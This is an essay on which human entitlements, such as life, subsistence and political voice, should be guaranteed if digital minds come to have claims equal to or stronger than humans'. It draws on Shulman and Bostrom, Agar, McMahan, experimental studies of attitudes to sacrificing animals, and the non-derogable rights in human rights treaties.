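# Which human entitlements should be guaranteed whatever the moral status of other minds

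## How other minds could have stronger claims than humans

Most moral and legal thinking assumes that no other creature matters more than a human. Animals count for something, but when an animal's life conflicts with a human's, common opinion and the law favor the human. Some philosophers now argue that computer technology could overturn this assumption. It might produce minds that benefit far more than humans from the same energy or money, that vastly outnumber humans, or that matter more. Ordinary moral principles might then favor those minds whenever their interests conflicted with those of humans. The question is what humans should still be guaranteed in that case.

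A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong at least partly because of what it does to the dog, whereas a smashed window matters because of its owner. Many philosophers think status comes in degrees, with adult humans at the top. Humans have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls "full moral status", which gives others a very strong reason not to kill them, experiment on them or make them suffer. Some accounts add strong reasons to help them and to treat them fairly.

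A digital mind is a computer system that has, or may well have, experiences or interests that matter morally. The definition includes interests because philosophers disagree about whether a being has to feel anything in order to matter. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system without feelings could in principle have an effective desire to act justly, which on one conception is part of what makes a being a person. Most specialists doubt that a computer system without feelings could fare well or badly. In a survey of 67 experts reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), the median estimate of the probability that such a system is possible was 10 percent.

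An entitlement is something a person has a right to, so someone else has a duty to provide it or leave it alone. A floor is the set of entitlements guaranteed to every human. Nobody may deprive a person of any of them for the benefit of others.

### From the utility monster to the digital mind

The worry began as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most total well-being. Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, a passage from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people sacrificed lose. Normally a utilitarian has good reason to share things out, because a second loaf of bread does less for a person than the first, and a hungry neighbor would get more from it. But every loaf does a utility monster more good than it would do any human, however many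 the monster has already had, so a utilitarian has to keep giving it bread until the humans starve. Nozick thought this conclusion was unacceptable.

Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a creature whose life was millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that he also saw that a large population could have claims as strong as such a creature's. Millions of beings with ordinary lives are easy to imagine, and together they can gain more than a human loses.

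Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treat the monster as something engineers might build. They consider Nozick's name for it pejorative and replace it with two terms.

A super-beneficiary is a being far better than any human at turning resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a mind could be one. It could run faster than a human brain. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It could also feel more pleasure. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, and no meal or mating brings a comparable gain as quickly, so natural selection would favor pain that is more intense than pleasure. An engineer designing a mind would not have to keep that imbalance. And if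 well-being consists in getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

That last example is weak, because many people will deny that satisfying such an idle wish benefits anyone, and some theories of well-being exclude unreasonable wishes. But Shulman and Bostrom's case doesn't depend on it. Some of the nine routes still apply on any account of well-being. It would also be a strange coincidence if the human brain had the best possible size and design for producing well-being.

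A super-patient is a being with higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more than a human's equal interests. If a human and a super-patient have equally bad headaches, and the only pill would relieve either equally well, the super-patient has the stronger claim to it. Having higher status is different from having more to gain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, there may be more reason to save a human than a rabbit because the human would lose more by dying, even if the two have the same status.

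Whether super-patients are possible is controversial. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks they are, because the psychological capacities that give humans their status come in degrees, and a being could have them to a superhuman degree. Opponents answer that every being past a certain threshold has full moral status, and that no being can have more, however clever it is. Both positions face objections. If status keeps rising with capacity, then more intelligent humans have a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent ones, which few people will accept. If there is a threshold, there may also be a higher one, based on capacities that humans lack. A being above it might then have stronger protection than humans have against being sacrificed for others.

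Numbers alone can produce the conflict, even if each digital mind has ordinary status and leads an ordinary life. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime.

Caviola and Saad asked their experts to suppose that the first digital mind, which they defined as a computer system with subjective experience, is a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answer was that within five years digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. The experts expected much less from super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would account for 7.5 percent of digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. So the number of digital minds looks likely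 to cause trouble sooner than the capacity of individual minds. However, the sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously, and some respondents doubted that anyone can compare or add up the welfare of such different beings. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But that estimate counts systems with outward marks of a mind, such as stable goals and general intelligence, whether or not they have any experiences.

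Philosophers disagree about whether any present system has moral status. Shiller thinks current systems have it only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that many popular theories are consistent with some existing systems having at least a little moral status. The problem about human entitlements arises even if such minds are only a future possibility, and philosophers are more open to that possibility. In a 2020 survey discussed in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward consciousness in future AI systems, and 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it.

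### One month for a human, or a year for ten digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom's simplest example involves no exotic pleasures and no higher status. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Ten minds for twelve months makes 120 mind-months, against one month for the human. If a month of life is worth about the same to each of them, spending the energy on the human means giving up 120 times the benefit. (In Shulman and Bostrom's vocabulary these minds are super-beneficiaries, since a low cost of living is one way to get more well-being out of a resource.)

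Any one of the ten digital minds stands to get twelve months, while the human stands to get only one. The human therefore has less to gain than each of them, even if their gains can't be added up. No single mind enjoys all 120 months, and gains to separate individuals may not combine into one large gain that can defeat a human's claim.

A better objection is that the human may have more than a month at stake. A person who goes without food dies and loses all the years they would have lived. Someone could save a digital mind to storage and restart it when energy is cheaper. This difference favors the human only if the shortage ends and somebody restarts the stored mind.

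Another reply is that the ten minds may not exist yet, and that nobody wrongs a merely possible being by not creating it. This will convince people who think morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. The reply bears on whether to create such minds but, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, it no longer applies once they exist. A simple utilitarian who assumes that everyone will comply must then conclude that humans should hand over everything, and die if they are no longer useful.

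### Sharing a basic income with minds that copy themselves

The other example is universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone out of taxes, which people often propose in case AI puts humans out of work. Shulman and Bostrom ask what happens if digital minds have as good a claim to the payment as humans do.

Some invented figures show how quickly it could go wrong. A state of one million people has a fixed fund, large enough to pay each of them twice what a human needs to live. It admits a thousand digital minds to the scheme, and their number doubles every month. After ten months there are slightly more than a million digital minds, and the payment has fallen by about half, to roughly what a human needs. A month later it is too little for a human to live on, though the digital minds are still comfortable. If each digital mind can live on a 120th of what a human needs, as in the energy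 example, the fund can support them until there are 240 million recipients, just before the end of the eighteenth month.

Replacing equal payments with equal benefits makes things worse for humans, because the money then goes wherever it buys the most life. A sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. The same copying may also push wages down toward the cost of running a machine, so most humans could not fall back on them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would need limits on the reproduction of digital minds in the short run. Human reproduction raises the same problem only in the very long run.

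### Why rejecting utilitarianism is not enough

The income example depends only on a limited budget, equal public payments to beings of equal status, and freedom to reproduce. It doesn't require anyone to maximize well-being or to compare welfare between humans and machines, so the doubts that some of Caviola and Saad's respondents had about such comparisons don't affect it. If each being also gets one vote, the copies soon form a majority with control over taxes and property law.

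Someone who believes in individual rights can still deny that anyone may seize a human's possessions for the sake of a super-beneficiary. That protection matters, but it settles very little about state aid or unclaimed natural resources, where the stronger claims of others reduce what humans can fairly ask for.

Reproductive liberty is probably the easiest of these principles to limit. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Human societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, so comparable limits on reproduction by digital minds need not be unfair discrimination. Such limits are a good way to prevent runaway copying, but they do much less for humans once a large digital population exists, and they don't address the claims of a few super-patients.

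Humans could instead openly favor their own kind, much as states put their own citizens ahead of poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone attracted to this view to first consider the history of similar doctrines, including racial supremacy. They add that appealing to social ties need not favor humans, since a person may have closer ties to an AI assistant or adviser than to a human on the other side of the world.

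*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats utilitarians at AI companies as the main threat. It attacks Shulman and Bostrom for a compromise that would leave humans 0.01 percent of resources, and recommends giving more weight to the well-being of individuals with whom one is more closely connected. But if people become attached to digital companions, this weighting could put those companions ahead of human strangers.

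A floor of guaranteed entitlements would limit what anyone may take from a human to meet the claims of other minds, however strong those claims turn out to be.

### Six candidates for the floor

Six entitlements are serious candidates:

- Life, meaning protection against being killed or left to die because others could make better use of the resources.
- Bodily integrity, or control over what others do to one's body.
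- Freedom from manipulation, which matters more if, as Bostrom and Shulman expect, powerful AI systems could find humans easy to persuade and new technology could act directly on human motivation.
- Subsistence, the material means to live.
- Political voice, a share in decisions that bind everyone, including decisions in which humans are a small minority.
- Control over human affairs, the power of humans as a group to run their own communities.

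Humans could have some of these six without the others. A human population could be safe and well fed for centuries without ever voting, or it could keep its votes while other minds shaped what it wanted to vote for. An argument that establishes one of the six may therefore give no support to another.

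## What makes an entitlement untradeable

Suppose a power company could keep a group of digital minds running by cutting off the electricity to a man on a ventilator. Whether his right to life protects him depends on how the guarantee works. There are at least four possibilities:

- An absolute prohibition. Nobody may cut him off, whatever depends on it.
- A constraint with a high threshold. Nobody may cut him off for a modest gain, but they may do so if enough lives depend on it.
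- Strict priority in distribution. Electricity goes to urgent needs, such as ventilators, before it goes to anything less urgent, however large the less urgent benefits are.
- A rule against case-by-case weighing. The company has no authority to compare his life with anyone else's. The law tells it to keep ventilators running and lists any exceptions in advance.

An entitlement is untradeable if larger benefits to other beings can't outweigh it case by case. A constraint with a threshold is therefore untradeable only below that threshold, which might be too high ever to be reached. All four structures make sense when everyone involved has equal status, but some may not work when someone with higher status needs the electricity.

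### Whether anything ranks above a person

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anyone could have higher moral status than a human person. On the view he favors, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, contrasts moral status on this view with wealth. Each extra dollar makes someone richer, but once a being reasons well enough to be a person, reasoning better does not raise its status. Buchanan's "moral equality assumption" is that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. A superintelligent machine with those characteristics would therefore have the same moral status as any other person.

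More and less intelligent humans have equal rights, which supports this view. Buchanan admits that a higher rank might exist even if humans can't imagine it. But he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes what it would take to reach that rank.

David DeGrazia replied that "post-persons", beings far superior to humans, would have as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false. A post-person is still a person, so if all persons are equal, post-persons can't outrank other persons. DeGrazia's comparison works better as a challenge to people who are confident they outrank animals than as proof that anything outranks people.

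Agar thinks that humans can be equal in moral status even if there is a higher status. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, past which no improvement in a capacity affects status, and a weak threshold, past which moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones could. Humans might all have the same status, just as a language school may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class.

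Agar argues that nobody can describe the higher rank because anyone who really understood the reasoning it requires could do that reasoning, and so would already have the rank. He still sees a reason to believe it exists. Rocks have no status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. If humans already know of three ranks, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if there were no higher one.

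This is fairly weak evidence. Rocks don't reason at all, so they hardly belong on a scale of reasoning, and without them Agar has only two ranks to generalize from. Agar compares his argument to the case for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from a single example, and claims only that his is stronger.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) tries to meet Buchanan's demand for a description. He suspects Buchanan is right that merely improving human capacities would not raise moral status, but he thinks enough improvement could produce new capacities, as self-consciousness emerged from the simpler minds of animals. A superior being might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view, which could serve moral agency better than empathy does. Or it might have a kind of free will that humans wrongly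 believe they have. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the view that humans would share the top rank with such beings "too congenial to be true".

Nobody has shown that any mind has a higher moral status than humans, and Buchanan may well be right. But a guarantee that depended on his being right would fail if he were wrong. Even if he is right, it wouldn't protect humans against super-beneficiaries or large numbers of digital minds, which can compete with humans without having a higher status.

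### How much protection a threshold leaves

McMahan also gives the clearest example of how higher status would affect a constraint with a threshold. Suppose everyone agrees that someone may kill one innocent person if it is the only way to prevent about 1,000 other innocent people from being wrongfully killed. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than humans, have a greater capacity for well-being, and have psychological capacities that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it plausible that killing one human could be permissible to save fewer than 1,000 supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved more than 1,000 humans, perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000.

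So the human loses some protection, but only some. If saving a supra-person counts for *w* times as much as saving a human, and the threshold is 1,000 humans, then the number of supra-persons needed is 1,000 divided by *w*. McMahan's figure of 950 corresponds to a *w* of about 1.05, and 900 to about 1.11. If *w* were 10, saving 100 supra-persons would be enough. If it were 1,000, saving one would be enough, and the human would have no protection left in a choice between lives. Even then, it wouldn't follow that anyone could kill a human to cure a supra-person's headache. (McMahan doesn't propose this formula, and status might not work as a simple multiplier.)

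The example doesn't isolate the effect of moral status, because supra-persons also have longer and better lives ahead of them. They therefore lose more by dying, and that alone might explain why fewer of them would be enough.

Shelly Kagan's graded view of status has a similar structure. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, explain that Kagan describes rights of different strengths, where a stronger right takes more good to outweigh. On this view, a human's right need not weaken when a superior being arrives, but it is more easily outweighed because benefits to that being count for more.

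Large numbers may be a bigger problem for thresholds than high status. It is rare for 1,000 human lives to depend on killing one person. If a data center held a million digital minds that nobody could restart, one power failure could put far more than 1,000 lives at stake. Situations that reach the same threshold could then be common.

### Emergencies and opportunities

McMahan's example concerns an emergency, where killing one person prevents many deaths. Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, where sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Such opportunities come up much more often than emergencies. The distinction matters a lot among humans. It might be acceptable to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town, but strict rules limit medical experiments on humans even when the experiments could do enormous good.

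Agar considers two explanations for why nobody may sacrifice people for opportunities. One is that people are capable of practical reason, which would still protect them if post-persons, beings of higher status, arrived. The other is that no one involved has higher status, in which case people would lose the protection when post-persons arrived. Agar favors the second because humans already sacrifice beings of lower status. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they conduct lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might use humans in the same way.

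If Agar is right, humans would lose most of their protection outside emergencies, not just 5 or 10 percent of it. But carrots and monkeys aren't capable of practical reason in Buchanan's sense, so the explanation Agar rejects fits these cases just as well. He would need an example of a being that is capable of practical reason but may still be sacrificed for a superior's benefit, and there is no uncontroversial one.

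Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answered that each rank covers a wide range of abilities, so the difference in treatment between ranks is probably large, as between language classes. That is possible, but nobody designed the ranks of moral status to be different, the way schools design language classes.

Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong because they would be especially needy, their needs would take precedence over human needs, and nobody has a duty to create them. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that higher status is possible but disputes this conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only as morality allows, yet he bases his prediction of how humans would fare on the treatment of animals, which humans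 often mistreat. Douglas says the right comparison is a world where humans treated animals only in justified ways. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed, depending on how much compensation morality required.

Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be justified even if humans ended up worse off. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world containing only animals. The persons will make the animals' lives worse, partly by sacrificing some of the animals, but many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. The case for creating post-persons might be stronger if existing humans could become post-persons, since they would benefit too.

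This is a good reply to Agar's claim about whether to create superior beings, but it does much less for an individual human once those beings exist. A person who dies in an experiment can't be compensated, and humans could be better off on average even if some died this way. A floor is a guarantee to each person. One way to provide it would be to allow narrow exceptions for emergencies and none for opportunities.

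### Fixed lines and the rules that need them

An absolute prohibition would avoid these calculations, because if no benefit can justify an act, the status of those who benefit is irrelevant. Everyone can also have this protection at once, as long as it only forbids acts. A company can refrain from killing both humans and superior minds, but it can't guarantee everyone electricity if there isn't enough.

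McMahan rejects absolute prohibitions because he thinks they attach enormous importance to trivial differences. Suppose torture is absolutely forbidden. Then even the mildest torture couldn't be justified to prevent an extreme catastrophe, but an act that is very slightly less bad for the victim, and doesn't quite count as torture, could be justified to prevent a far smaller one. McMahan thinks any absolute ban has the same problem. An absolute ban on killing, for example, would not cover some acts that lead to a death slightly less directly than the acts it forbids.

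The best reply is that people often need a line even if its exact position is arbitrary. Someone who turns eighteen tomorrow is no less mature than someone who turned eighteen today. But a fixed voting age is better than having officials judge each teenager's maturity, because they would make mistakes and some would favor teenagers who agreed with them. Similarly, a ban on killing humans to benefit others might occasionally give the wrong result and still be better than letting somebody decide each case on its merits.

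This is especially plausible for dealings with superior minds. Humans can check whether the company cut off the ventilator, but they can't easily check whether the minds it saved had higher status, particularly if Agar is right that humans could never properly understand what higher status requires. Agar thinks humans should defer to sincere beings who reason better than they do, and he compares this to accepting a better mathematician's word that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But a superior mind might gain a great deal from being believed, while the mathematician gains nothing.

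The reply gives more support to a rule against weighing than to an absolute prohibition. It shows that nobody should have the authority to decide, in the middle of a particular conflict, that this is the exception, but it doesn't show that killing one person is always wrong. The rule can still contain exceptions if they are narrow and written down beforehand. Human rights law similarly specifies which rights governments may and may not suspend in an emergency.

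However, if whoever chooses the rule picks the one that does the most good overall, they have to give full weight to the interests of superior minds. For example, reserving farmland for humans might prevent some wrongful evictions but harm digital minds far more than it helped humans. So a defender of the rule has to argue that humans are entitled to it, not only that it prevents mistakes. The argument from mistakes would also weaken if superior minds proved to be reliable judges, though humans would need a way to find that out.

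### Who gets scarce supplies first

Entitlements to supplies such as food require more than a ban on harming people. Strict priority is a more natural structure for them, since it meets urgent needs in full before putting any resources toward lesser ones. Ventilators would get all the electricity they needed before a super-beneficiary got any for pleasure, even if it would get a million times more pleasure from the electricity than any human could.

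Strict priority helps humans much less if the superior mind needs the electricity to survive. Both needs are then equally urgent, so putting urgent needs first favors neither, and the outcome may depend on status or numbers. This happens in Shulman and Bostrom's example of one human and ten digital minds competing for energy. Protecting the human in that case would mean setting aside each human's basic share before considering anyone else's needs. That goes further than putting urgent needs first and requires a separate argument.

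A priority rule could also favor the superior minds. Agar expects post-persons to meet all their own needs before giving humans any benefits, because humans treat animals in roughly this way. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help produce an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for it. So it matters whether a priority rule ranks needs by their urgency or by who has them.

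What counts as urgent must also have a limit. Otherwise, keeping one very sick human alive for a few more days could use up all the resources available for other purposes.

### What people think about sacrificing animals

Nozick described a simple way to combine constraints with weighing, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, anyone may sacrifice an animal if the total benefit is greater than the loss, but stringent constraints protect people, and nobody may sacrifice a person for the sake of animals. Several philosophers have taken something like this to be common sense. If a superior mind applied the same scheme with itself in the place of people, humans would be in the place of animals, and anyone could sacrifice them whenever the total benefit was greater than the loss.

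Kahane and Caviola report ten studies, with 4,662 participants, on whether people think about animals this way. In one of them, 918 people imagined an outbreak of a rare virus that threatened to kill 100 individuals. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy individuals of the same species, who would all die. Different participants read about humans, chimpanzees, dogs, panda bears, pigs or squirrels. They rated killing the ten from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 meaning neither right nor wrong.

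The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. Kahane and Caviola also asked how many individuals would have to be saved for killing the ten to be right. Sixty-five percent said no number would justify killing ten humans, compared with 25 percent for pigs and 39 percent for squirrels. Among those who gave a number, the average was 201 humans or 51 pigs, whereas a utilitarian would have said 11 in every case.

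People seem to apply constraints to animals too, but weaker ones. A further study with 124 participants measured their reluctance to harm the few separately from their desire to save the many. They were much less reluctant to harm animals than humans, but their desire to save the many was about the same for both. The pattern also appeared when participants thought something real was at stake. The researchers told 208 Oxford students about a planned program of painful experiments, on either 50 human infants or 50 young pigs, to develop a medicine for thousands of others of the same species. Students could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against it. They gave an average of 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs.

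The averages may exaggerate how many individuals accept a weak constraint, since some participants were nearly absolutist about animals and others nearly utilitarian. Participants were also slightly reluctant to destroy ten chairs or paintings to save a hundred, with an average rating of 5.83, which Kahane and Caviola see as an extremely weak constraint on harming objects. Some participants may instead have avoided the end of the scale, and if so, part of the apparent constraint on harming animals also reflects that habit rather than a moral view.

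The 65 percent figure is awkward for McMahan, who thinks most people aren't absolutists even about killing humans. But the answer depends on the question. Another study left out the virus and asked only about killing 10 individuals to save 100:

| Kill 10 | Save 100 | Said it was right | Said no number would make it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Humans | Humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
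| Pigs | Pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

These figures are some evidence against Agar's view that protection depends on rank. People were almost as willing to kill pigs for other pigs as for humans, so pigs seem to be weakly protected because of what people think of pigs rather than the beneficiaries' higher rank. If superior minds judged humans similarly, humans might not lose their protection just because the beneficiaries outranked them. The evidence is limited because approval was already about 80 percent, which left little room for it to rise, and because the question was about saving lives, not the opportunities Agar discusses.

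### What humans would owe animals

Anyone who asks superior minds to respect a floor has to give them a reason, and the reason may apply to animals as well.

Being human is a poor basis for an untradeable entitlement, because superior minds could just as easily favor their own kind. Still, it does seem to influence people's judgments. In another of the vaccine studies, 103 participants considered either chimpanzees or humans with severe cognitive impairments, described as having lower cognitive capacities than chimpanzees. The average rating for killing ten to save a hundred was 6.72 for the chimpanzees and 3.64 for the humans. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people see such a large moral gap between humans and animals partly because they are biased toward their own species, and that on a defensible view the gap would be considerably smaller.

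Practical reason is a better basis, since most adult humans have it and most animals don't. But it leaves out some of the humans the guarantee is meant to protect. McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human. Nobody in his society proposes doing the same to a human whose psychological capacities are lower than the chimpanzee's. He thinks nobody has yet explained how both judgments can be right.

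The capacity to suffer, and to have a life that goes well or badly, would cover nearly all of these humans and many animals too. Animals could still have fewer entitlements than humans, or weaker ones. A pig has no use for a vote, so political voice can rest on practical reason, while protection from being killed or hurt rests on the capacities pigs share with humans. And on a graded view like Kagan's, killing a pig could require less justification than killing a human.

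It would still rule out a lot of what humans now do. McMahan thinks the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without is trivial, and that people who campaign for the rights of humans with severe cognitive disabilities ought to become vegetarians. Nozick also thought that the extra benefits Americans get from eating animals don't justify it. Under "utilitarianism for animals", humans might be utility monsters, always gaining more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost. Nozick rejected the view partly because this would make animals "too subordinate" to people.

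Research on animals is a harder case because the benefits can be large. British regulation relies on weighing the harms to animals against the expected benefits. Kahane and Caviola note that other philosophers cite this as an example of utilitarian thinking about animals. If superior minds gave humans the same kind of protection, they would have to take human suffering into account but could still go ahead with a valuable enough experiment, so the protection would not be a floor. Someone who thinks humans should have a stronger guarantee needs to explain why animals shouldn't, or accept tighter limits on animal research.

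Humans wouldn't lose their own claims by failing to treat animals properly. A thief still has a right not to be robbed, and many humans, such as young children, aren't responsible for how others treat animals. But if humans say that higher status entitles them to kill animals for minor benefits, they can't consistently object when a being of still higher status says the same about them.

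## Rights that may not be suspended in human rights law

Governments often want to set rights aside when the stakes seem high. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, allows a government to suspend many of its obligations in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. The Covenant also lists some rights that no government may suspend even then. These non-derogable rights are the closest thing in existing law to a guaranteed minimum.

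### How a government suspends rights

Suppose an earthquake wrecks half of a country's power grid, and the government wants to ban travel and public meetings for a month. Article 4 of the Covenant sets the conditions, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains them. (The Committee is the group of experts that monitors the treaty.)

To suspend rights after an earthquake, a government has to show that the earthquake threatens the life of the nation, and many disasters don't. The *Siracusa Principles* require an actual or imminent danger that affects the whole population. The danger must threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights.

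The government must then officially proclaim a state of emergency, following its own constitution. The situation must strictly require each measure, including how long it lasts, where it applies and what it forbids. No measure may violate the country's other obligations under international law, or discriminate solely on grounds of race, color, sex, language, religion or social origin.

The government in this example would probably fail the strict necessity test. The Covenant already allows some restrictions on movement and assembly in ordinary times, and the Committee thinks these are generally enough in a natural disaster.

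A government that suspends a right must immediately tell the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again when it extends or ends the emergency. Governments haven't always complied, and the Committee has sometimes learned of an emergency only while considering a country's regular report.

All this allows for emergencies but not for Agar's supreme opportunities, however large the benefit.

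### The seven articles that stay in force

Seven articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights may not be suspended, even in a public emergency. The Human Rights Committee explains that some are protected in this way partly because they express peremptory norms, the rules of international law that no state may set aside, and others because suspending them could never become necessary.

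- Life (Article 6). This is one of the Committee's examples of a peremptory norm.
- Freedom from torture, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and from medical experiments without consent (Article 7). This is the Committee's other example.
- Freedom from slavery and servitude (Article 8). The Committee gives no specific reason, but the ban on slavery is also a peremptory norm.
- Freedom from prison for failing to fulfill a contract (Article 11). The Committee says it can never become necessary to suspend this right. Jailing debtors doesn't help anyone to repel an invasion.
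- No punishment for acts that were not crimes at the time (Article 15). A likely reason is that a government facing a new danger can outlaw dangerous conduct from today onward, so it has no need to punish what people lawfully did yesterday.
- Recognition as a person before the law (Article 16). Without it, someone would have no standing to claim any other right in court, which is probably why it is on the list.
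- Freedom of thought, conscience and religion (Article 18). The Committee says that suspending this right can never become necessary either.

The list of rights that may not be suspended doesn't rank rights by importance. It includes freedom from debtors' prison but not the right to a fair trial, which few people would consider less important. The right to a fair trial would be hard to respect in full during a war, whereas a government can always refrain from imprisoning people for debt.

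The Committee addresses some of the omissions by holding that no emergency can justify taking hostages, detaining people secretly or abandoning the presumption of innocence, and that prisoners must always be able to ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful. It argues in part that rights that may not be suspended need procedures to protect them. For example, a ban on torture gives little protection to a prisoner whom no judge is allowed to see.

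### Three treaties with different lists

The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) have similar emergency clauses, in Articles 15 and 27 respectively, but their lists of rights that may not be suspended differ.

| Right | Covenant | European Convention | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
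| Freedom from torture and ill-treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retroactive punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thought, conscience and religion | Yes | No | Conscience and religion |
| Freedom from prison for debt | Yes | No | No |
| Family, name, nationality and the rights of children | No | No | Yes |
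| Participation in government | No | No | Yes |
| Court procedures essential to the listed rights | Not in the text, but the Committee adds them | No | Yes |

All three lists contain the same four rights. This agreement about what matters most is not fully independent, because the European clause is based on an early draft of the Covenant's, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). Protocols that states can join separately have since added two bans to the European list, on the death penalty and on trying someone twice for the same offense. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause.

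Participation in government is the most striking difference. The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* gives every citizen the right to vote, to stand for election and to have equal access to public service, and no emergency can suspend these rights. A good argument for this is that voters can remove a government that invents an emergency or refuses to end one, but only if it holds elections. After army colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, their government tried to suspend rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints, found that there was no emergency to justify this.

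There is also a reasonable argument for letting governments suspend political participation, since a fair election may be impossible when half of the voters have fled a war. The other two treaties allow suspension in such cases.

Even the American list doesn't follow one principle consistently. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights explains, in a passage reproduced in the Carter Center's *Case of Castañeda Gutman v. México*, that political rights, together with freedom of expression, association and assembly, make democracy possible. But governments may suspend those three freedoms. A government could therefore ban the opposition's rallies and still hold an election on time, if it could show that the emergency strictly required the ban.

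The lists seem to reflect which rights the drafters thought most important, which they thought a government could uphold in an emergency, and which abuses they feared. They are useful precedents, but copying one would also copy judgments about the burden of each right that may not hold for digital minds. A right that places no burden on a human government might require a great sacrifice if it kept resources from a super-beneficiary.

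Of the six candidates for the floor, only life and the core of bodily integrity are on every list. Political voice is on one list. The Covenant's protection of freedom of thought is somewhat relevant to manipulation. Subsistence is on none of the lists, although the UN's separate treaty on economic and social rights has a doctrine of minimum core obligations. Control over human affairs is also on none of them, although many lawyers regard the self-determination of peoples as a peremptory norm.

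### Non-derogable rights can have exceptions

A right is non-derogable if an emergency gives the government no extra power to override it. Such a right is not necessarily absolute, which would mean that nothing could ever justify overriding it.

Freedom of religion can be limited even though it can't be suspended. Under Article 18, a government may never dictate what people believe, but it may limit how they practice a religion if the law provides for the limit and the limit is necessary for a purpose such as public safety or health. A government might therefore be able to close crowded places of worship during an epidemic, but declaring an emergency wouldn't exempt it from these conditions.

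The right to life also has exceptions. The Covenant forbids depriving anyone of life "arbitrarily", which implies that some killings are permissible. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) states that the right is not absolute and gives self-defense as its main example. The defender must face imminent death or serious injury, have no adequate alternative, use no more force than the threat requires, and direct that force only at the attacker. Countries that still have the death penalty may use it only for the most serious crimes, under strict conditions.

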